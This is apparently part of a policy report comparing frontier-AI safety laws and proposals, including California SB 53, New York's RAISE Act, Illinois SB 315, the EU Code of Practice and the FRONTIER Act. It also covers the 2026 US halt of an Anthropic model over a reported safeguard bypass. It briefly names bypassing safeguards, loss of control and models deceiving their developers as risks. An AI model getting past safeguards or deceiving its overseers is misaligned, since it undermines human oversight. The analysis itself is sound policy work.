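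Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found. Officials claimed the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that Amazon had got the model to do only routine defensive work. Anthropic also tested eight other models, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

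If Anthropic's comparison is right, the marginal risk from what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could repeat the comparison, and the government gave no public evidence against it at the time. Officials still had some reason to worry on 12 June, because a trick that gets past a safeguard once may work for more dangerous requests, and they could not have established the trick's limits in a day.

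Each side blamed the other for the lack of an orderly process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every bypass. It later said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

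Administration officials described the controls as a last resort after Anthropic dismissed their concerns. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the new order. But the order did not say when a developer must withdraw a model, so Anthropic could not have known from the warning what to expect.

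The halt ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The episode resembled an if-then rule in that release waited for a better safeguard, but officials had not set the condition or the safeguard beforehand.

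Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and another official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. News reports also mentioned a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass, but they did not give the evidence for it. The letter and the earlier dispute are documented, but any causal link between them is inferred.

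### Voluntary testing after the halt

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. An official had already told Axios that future models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Also on 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime.

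By 3 August the administration had completed the voluntary framework required by the June order. It still had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner complained in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Trump described this as "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

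A developer in the United States may therefore have to satisfy officials before releasing its most capable models, without knowing what result they want. This gives the developer less certainty than a licensing law would, and the public can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

### Would a rule help China?

Opponents of binding rules often argue that the United States would lose ground to China, because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, who can catch up while American models wait for release. Davis Wright Tremaine describes several of Trump's earlier orders as attempts to ensure that the country "wins the AI race", partly by displacing state laws.

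This objection is stronger when the wait is longer. A 30-day review delays a model by a month at most, but a developer could lose its whole lead while building a safeguard that takes years. The objection is also weaker when the required safeguard is protection against theft, because releasing a model sooner does little to preserve an American lead if China can copy it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that China may already be stealing model weights from American companies, and that Congress could require developers to secure their models against theft before they train more powerful ones.

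The administration has used the Chinese threat to justify both less and more control over AI. It opposed state regulation to win the race, then cut off Fable 5 partly because Chinese military intelligence might use it. Fear of China is a reason to avoid needless delay, but it is not enough to determine which delays are needless.

### Is the evidence good enough?

Others shared Newsom's view that legislators lacked the evidence for a rule like SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill, and Karnofsky thought that year that such laws were probably premature. Laws are harder to revise than company policies, so a threshold in the wrong place could burden harmless models for years.

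In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Li and other academics, including Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, called for more research on AI's risks and more openness from developers. They also proposed a blueprint that maps conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to the policies that should follow. As with company commitments, legislators could agree on such a plan without agreeing on how likely the danger is.

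A blueprint could have helped in June 2026. Suppose it had contained this rule: if a bypass gives attackers an ability that no other available model offers, the developer withdraws the model within a day; otherwise, the developer fixes the problem while the model stays on sale. Officials and Anthropic would then have had to make the same comparison, between Fable 5 and less capable models, and the result would have decided whether Fable 5 was withdrawn. After the halt, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses, which would be useful for writing such rules. It would score how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could find it.

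The proposal works less well when no quick test can show whether its condition is met, as in the grey zone over biological weapons. A blueprint for that danger would also have to specify what happens while the answer is unknown. But officials may act on poor evidence even without a rule. In June they withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users over what Anthropic described as verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

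### Who would gain from a rule, and who would control it?

Start-up founders and investors fear that safety rules would protect the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers and testing. Sacks has accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to obtain such rules. Even the voluntary review could favour established developers, Kristian Stout writes in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). SB 1047 would have spared most start-ups by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train, but it would still have burdened a young company trying to join the leaders.

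Discretion can also favour particular companies. Under the June order, officials and developers together choose the trusted partners who get a new model early, and those partners may gain an advantage over their competitors. The June halt began with reports from other companies, some of which may have had commercial interests in the outcome. There is no evidence that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, acted to gain an advantage. But a rival could misuse a process in which a private phone call can start a shutdown, and published criteria would make such misuse harder.

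Other opponents worry more about officials than companies. Officials with the power to block models could use it to punish a company they dislike or demand political favours. The June halt made this worry more concrete. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". European politicians argued that their countries could not rely on technology that Washington might switch off overnight.

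Supporters of a law can answer that officials already have this power, since Commerce shut down an AI model in an afternoon even though Congress had never passed a rule for such models. Just Security warned that without broader regulation, the department might only be able to issue private directives to single companies. A law could require officials to publish their criteria, give reasons and defend them before a judge within days. It would also give officials firmer legal authority, since courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic importance. But these protections only work if officials respect them, and a permanent licensing power would give officials far more occasions to intervene than a disputed reading of export law does. The case for a law is therefore strongest if the law also limits the use of other powers for the same purpose.

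### Open weights and the shortage of testers

Meta and many researchers also argued that SB 1047 would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, because anyone could modify a published model and the original developer might be blamed for any resulting harm. Open models let universities and small companies study and adapt AI without depending on a few large firms. Legislators partly addressed the objection by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result, and by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

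But nobody can recall published weights, which is also the best argument for testing before release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that it and its partners controlled. If it had published the weights, the Commerce letter would have come too late. An American rule would not stop foreign developers from publishing their weights, which limits what the rule could achieve but doesn't make an American release any safer. In 2024, a federal review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the models' abilities and be ready to act, which is close to a conditional rule.

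A rule based on tests also needs people who can run them, and the government has few. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its entire annual budget would pay for about five trials like the one that tested novices in the laboratory. In the spring, the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned within months, and by November the centre, by then renamed again, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

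CAISI's small size is a strong reason not to make every release wait for its approval now, because it could delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. It is a weaker reason to rule out such a requirement forever, since Congress could give the centre more money and a secure legal status. OpenAI has asked policymakers to support it better. Private testers could do some of the work, but Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who favours mandatory reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. However, without a legal duty to test models, Congress has had little pressure to pay for more testers, and the shortage then becomes a reason not to create that duty.

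### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll doesn't show how many wanted rules on releasing models, since data centres also raise local questions about electricity and water. Wiblin, who welcomed the result, ranked AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing.

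A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass one. Trump could still veto it, and overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means winning over 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get this support at today's level of concern without weakening the rules until they were of little use. He sees better prospects for narrower measures with support in both parties, such as mandatory incident reporting, and for provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

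The elections have also changed the dispute over preemption. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was reworking a federal bill in November so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Some of those states could pass their own rules while Congress and the president disagree.

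Congressional committees can investigate without Trump's approval. Several incoming Democratic chairs have promised to examine AI companies and their ties to the White House, and could demand the unpublished testing framework and the government's evidence for the June halt.

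## What do the laws already passed require?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. The three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose their test results. None forbids releasing a model with bad results. The European rules come closer to such a ban, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

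The newest law is Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
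| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or designated by the European Commission |
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, who must justify it to the regulator |
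| Effect of a bad test result | Disclosure, plus whatever the developer's own framework requires | As in California | As in California | A signatory must hold the model back if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable |
| Who can check | The attorney general, helped by whistleblowers | A new state office and the attorney general | A yearly independent auditor, a state agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office, which can test models itself |
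| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | No, starts in stages in January 2027 and January 2028 | Yes; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

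### How a promise becomes enforceable

California's legislators required each company to decide for itself how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and made its answer binding. The full text of the law, in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework that covers ten subjects. The developer must describe how it sets and tests its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies depending on the results, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined.

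Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model above its biological threshold until an outside team has tried for two weeks to extract weapons advice from it and failed. Before 2026, a company that released the model after only one week of testing would have broken a promise and faced criticism. Now the attorney general can sue it, and the company's own document would be the main evidence.

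By the day it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It may black out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

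The act doesn't give any official the power to inspect companies routinely, so employees may be the best source of evidence that a company is breaking its rules. The act bars companies from punishing staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

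SB 53 also settles part of the argument over marginal risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Information from a model doesn't count towards this if people can already get substantially the same information from a public source, such as a textbook, that isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't discount information its model provides because a rival's chatbot already provides it.

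The penalty is small for the companies concerned. The act requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any of them. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat one careless release as one violation or as several. It also doesn't authorize anyone to stop a release, and the only court orders it provides for protect whistleblowers.

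The revenue test also leaves a gap. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue doesn't have to write a framework or publish its risk assessments. It must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York nearly barred large developers from deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act included that ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the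 text with language from California's law.

Under the amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer still may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Neither requirement depends on test results. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

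New York is stricter than California in some smaller ways. Its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, whereas California requires them only to describe their approach. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. In both states, such an incident must involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act and consider adding disclosure requirements. The state could therefore demand more informative frameworks without a new law, but the act does not mention any power for the office to set capability thresholds.

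Illinois's main addition is an independent audit, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires of large developers every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties as violating the framework, according to an earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly.

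California's legislators removed an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York removed a similar one after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois audit makes it harder for a company to break its own rules unnoticed. But the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own standards, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

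Lawyers disagree about when some of Illinois's duties begin. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says most begin on 1 January 2027 and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) puts release reports and incident reports in 2028 as well. Wilson Sonsini's reading fits the text better, because the later date appears only in the clauses on the framework and the audit. Oddly, though, it means that in 2027 a developer must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require.

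### A company can promise less

The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the rule it must follow. Suppose one developer promises to keep any model above its threshold off the market until outside testers approve the safeguards, while another promises to "take the results into account". If both release the same dangerous model without outside approval, only the first has clearly broken the law. The more careful developer takes on more legal risk by being specific, which gives its lawyers a reason to suggest vaguer wording next time.

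A company can also change its framework. California, New York and Illinois all require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that companies weaken commitments without explaining why. But the company may publish its justification after the change has taken effect, and no official has to accept that justification.

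A company can also limit what the law can reach by keeping its voluntary policy separate from the document it writes to comply, as Anthropic did with SB 53. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote a second document for California and other regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that exceeded or otherwise differed from the law's requirements.

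In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Two months later it withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 probably would not have prevented this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework. The law would then have required Anthropic to publish the new text and justify it within 30 days, and Anthropic published and explained the change anyway. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise in secret but does little to stop it from doing so openly.

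The separation matters more when a company breaks a promise that is still in its policy. The attorney general can sue over the breach if the promise is in the compliance framework, but has a harder case if it is only in a voluntary policy. California defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. The state could also argue that a company that advertises a safety policy and ignores it has misled the public about how it manages risk. No court has ruled on either argument. It is equally uncertain whether the state could enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development, which OpenAI left out of its compliance framework.

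Companies have good reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from the legal document. A voluntary policy can include experimental ideas that a company would not risk writing down if every failure could lead to a lawsuit. The legal document can also be broader. Anthropic's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, according to the company's voluntary commitments page, and GovAI notes that the framework also covers radiological and nuclear risks, which the 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy no longer does. GovAI also finds that the Risk Reports Anthropic now publishes voluntarily contain roughly the information that California lets companies submit in confidence.

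Even a modest framework is more than some companies had published before these laws, and California's statute also led xAI to rewrite its existing framework. The laws seem better at bringing the least open developers up to a minimum than at holding the most ambitious ones to their strongest promises.

### The European duty not to proceed

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These requirements apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the EU threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Act has no revenue test, so a laboratory with little income is covered once it puts such a model on the European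 market.

The Act is vague about how to do these things. The Code of Practice gives the details, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most serious risks. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The European Commission (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

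The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company that has signed it decides whether to go ahead with a model. The company first defines levels of risk for each danger. For biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, these levels must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company then explains how it will use the levels to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. When it applies the levels to a model, it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

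If the company finds the risk acceptable, it may continue. If not, it has to reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before proceeding, which may mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model. Commitment 4 of the Code, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, requires this decision for development and use as well as release.

This has the form of an if-then rule and is backed by fines. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

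But the developer still decides what counts as acceptable. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of mass casualties or a maximum score for a model. A company could define a measurable level of help that a model gives novices with weapons, and still conclude that fairly weak safeguards make that level acceptable. The European duty therefore depends on how well companies define acceptable risk, and Stelling and colleagues found that they did this poorly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft that an imaginary developer could adapt to the Code, leaves some sections as placeholders for a real company to fill in. The strength of the company's commitment depends on what it writes there.

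The Code is still considerably stricter than the state laws, mainly because a regulator can question the company's assessment. According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report explains how the company analysed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The Code also generally expects independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified testers.

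A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. But under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. These powers don't depend on the thresholds the provider chose, so a weak framework protects its provider less in Europe than in California. How useful the powers are depends on whether the Commission has enough skilled staff to challenge a provider's analysis, and whether it would act against a popular American product.

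The public sees less of the process in Europe. Signatories give their full frameworks and reports to the AI Office, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Limited disclosure is appropriate for sensitive biological tests, but it also means outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator is scrutinizing the signatories rigorously.

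### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no lawsuit under SB 53 and no Commission fine under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had become public. This is weak evidence about whether companies are complying, because SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months and the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four. Models on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

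On 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first yearly report on safety incidents, and the state's attorney general the first on whistleblowers' complaints. Both reports will combine and anonymise the cases, so readers may learn how many there were but not which company was responsible. The state's Department of Technology must also advise by then on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer are out of date.

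New York's first incident report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, unless the federal government's attempts to override the state laws succeed.

### One result, one week before launch

To see how the duties differ, suppose a large American developer plans to release a model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU on 15 December 2026. On 8 December, the model scores above the company's own threshold for biological capability. Its framework requires the company to tighten protection of the weights and add classifiers that block weapons advice before selling any such model.

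In California the company must follow that framework. If the safeguards aren't ready, it must delay the launch or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't have to tell the state about the score before launch, because a test result without harm or deception is not a critical safety incident. But the report it publishes by launch day must summarise the assessment and its result, apart from details it may lawfully redact. An employee who believes the company is about to break its framework can go to the attorney general straight away.

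The company could instead raise its threshold above the model's score on 10 December and launch five days later without the safeguards. It would have until 9 January to publish the new framework and its justification for the change. The public would still learn the result, and the attorney general might argue that the justification was misleading. But if the justification was honest, SB 53 contains no clear ground for a penalty. A company whose framework had promised only to "review" high scores wouldn't need to change it to launch without the safeguards.

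New York and Illinois would require nothing on 15 December, because their laws would not yet be in force. If the launch were delayed until mid-January, the company would need a disclosure statement on file in both states. New York would also require the framework and the release report, and breaking the framework would have the same consequences as in California. Illinois would require the release report too, if Wilson Sonsini's reading is right. From 2028 an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, but the audit is yearly, so the finding might come many months after the launch.

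In the EU, the score would not automatically block the release either. If the company had signed the Code, it would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, given the safeguards in place and a margin for error. It could not put the model on the market if its own criteria required the classifiers and they were unfinished. Raising the threshold that week would be harder to get away with than in California, because the Code (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to record how and why it changed its framework and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The company would also have to justify the release in its Model Report.

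A developer that had not signed would still have to assess and reduce the risk under the Act, but it could propose its own way of showing it had done so. In both cases, the company could launch without waiting for the AI Office's opinion. If the Commission later judged the safeguards inadequate, it could ask for the model's withdrawal, but that would come too late if the company had published the weights.

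## How would proposed US laws let the government block a model?

No American AI law lets an official order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, as the European Commission can, but several proposals made since June 2026 would. Most would give this power to the Commerce Department and let courts review its use. They differ on how dangerous a model must look before officials can act, and on how much the developer decides for itself.

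The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June and showed members of Congress a draft bill based on it in October. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a draft whose terms are public only through press reports.

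| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's framework (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Senate draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in three size tiers | Developers that use more than 10^25 operations and earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | The largest developers | Developers of the most advanced models |
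| Risks that count | Weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime or theft by an unsupervised model, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three | For blocking: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear weapons |
| Who tests | The developer, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer and an evaluator registered with Commerce | The developer, and possibly government auditors |
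| Finding that allows a block | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Not settled |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | The government, subject to challenge in court |
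| What the government must show | A preliminary determination, then a written finding with reasons | One of four listed violations | Evidence that persuades the judge | Not settled |
| Remedy | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use | Fines, a ban on releasing further models, or limits on existing ones | A halt to release or use | A block on release |
| Effect on state law | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | None, unless the federal law is at least as strong | Overrides some rules on the same three subjects | Overrides rules on some risks |

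In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, which would apply whatever a model's test results were.

### Who must do what under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act adds duties as a company grows. It measures revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
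| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of whether it does so |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier and need no safety framework. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, because either revenue or spending is enough to qualify. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

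For large developers, the bill works much like the state laws, and each company still sets its own thresholds. But the US attorney general could ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply, as well as a fine. If a company's framework ruled out a release, a judge could block it before launch. California's law provides only for a fine in that situation.

The bill's main new feature is the independent verification organisation, a private body that Commerce licenses to assess very large developers. An applicant must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The verifier then gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least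 every six months.

If the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. The verifier must also send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that a new capability invalidates an earlier approval.

The verifier can't veto a release, and a company can launch a model between two reports. A company faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it refuses access or fails to respond, but the bill doesn't list rejecting a recommended correction as a violation. The bill requires Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". These rules might cover a company that rejects a correction, but the clause is in the part about licensing verifiers and may apply only to them.

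Verifiers have some reason to be strict. Commerce must revoke their licence if a model they approved turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless they can show that they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Lawsuits from victims are less of a threat, because the bill protects verifiers from being sued over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

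### Why "acceptable" risk is not a capability threshold

The verifier judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a capability threshold. Two models are equally able to help amateurs make a weapon and have the same safeguards. Each has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $5 trillion, so the expected loss is

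1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion.

The first model is a general assistant that should bring society $100 billion of benefits. These outweigh the expected loss, so it passes. The second is a specialised product worth $5 billion, which is less than the expected loss, so it fails. Under a capability threshold, both models would need the same safeguards, because they can do the same dangerous thing.

A developer can pass the balancing test by making its model safer or by showing that the model is more useful. In the example, the test allows the general assistant up to a 2% chance of disaster, but the specialised product only 0.1%. The most capable models will often be the most useful, so the test could allow more danger as models improve.

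There are good reasons to count benefits. Regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if they help enough patients, and a rule that ignored benefits could keep a valuable research tool off the market because of an unlikely danger. But the side effects of a medicine mostly harm the patients who take it, while a pandemic started with a model's help would also kill people who had never used the model. The bill doesn't specify whose estimate of the benefits to use, and the developer will usually have the most detailed one.

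The test also needs a probability that nobody can measure well. If experts put the chance of disaster from the general assistant between 0.01% and 5%, the expected loss would be between $500 million and $250 billion. The assistant's $100 billion of benefits would outweigh the low estimate but not the high one, so a verifier would face the same uncertainty as a company trying to apply a threshold.

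### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", regardless of the result of the balancing test. A verifier that finds such a risk in a model whose safeguards fail the balancing test must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can act against frontier developers in any tier, with or without a referral, and can decline to act on a referral.

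The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It largely borrows California's definition of a catastrophic risk, under which a risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the bill doesn't require the disaster itself to be near, so the Secretary could act against a model that gives amateurs dangerous help today even if nobody has tried to use it for an attack. A developer would argue that this reading leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning, and the courts might have to decide.

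The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The company then has ten days to request a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones can bring ten years in prison.

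An order can apply only while specified safeguards are missing. It must also state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. Officials would in effect be writing an if-then rule for one model after the danger had appeared. If Commerce had published a testing method, they would have to apply it before making the finding for a final order. The bill doesn't require Commerce to publish one, so Commerce would keep more freedom if it didn't.

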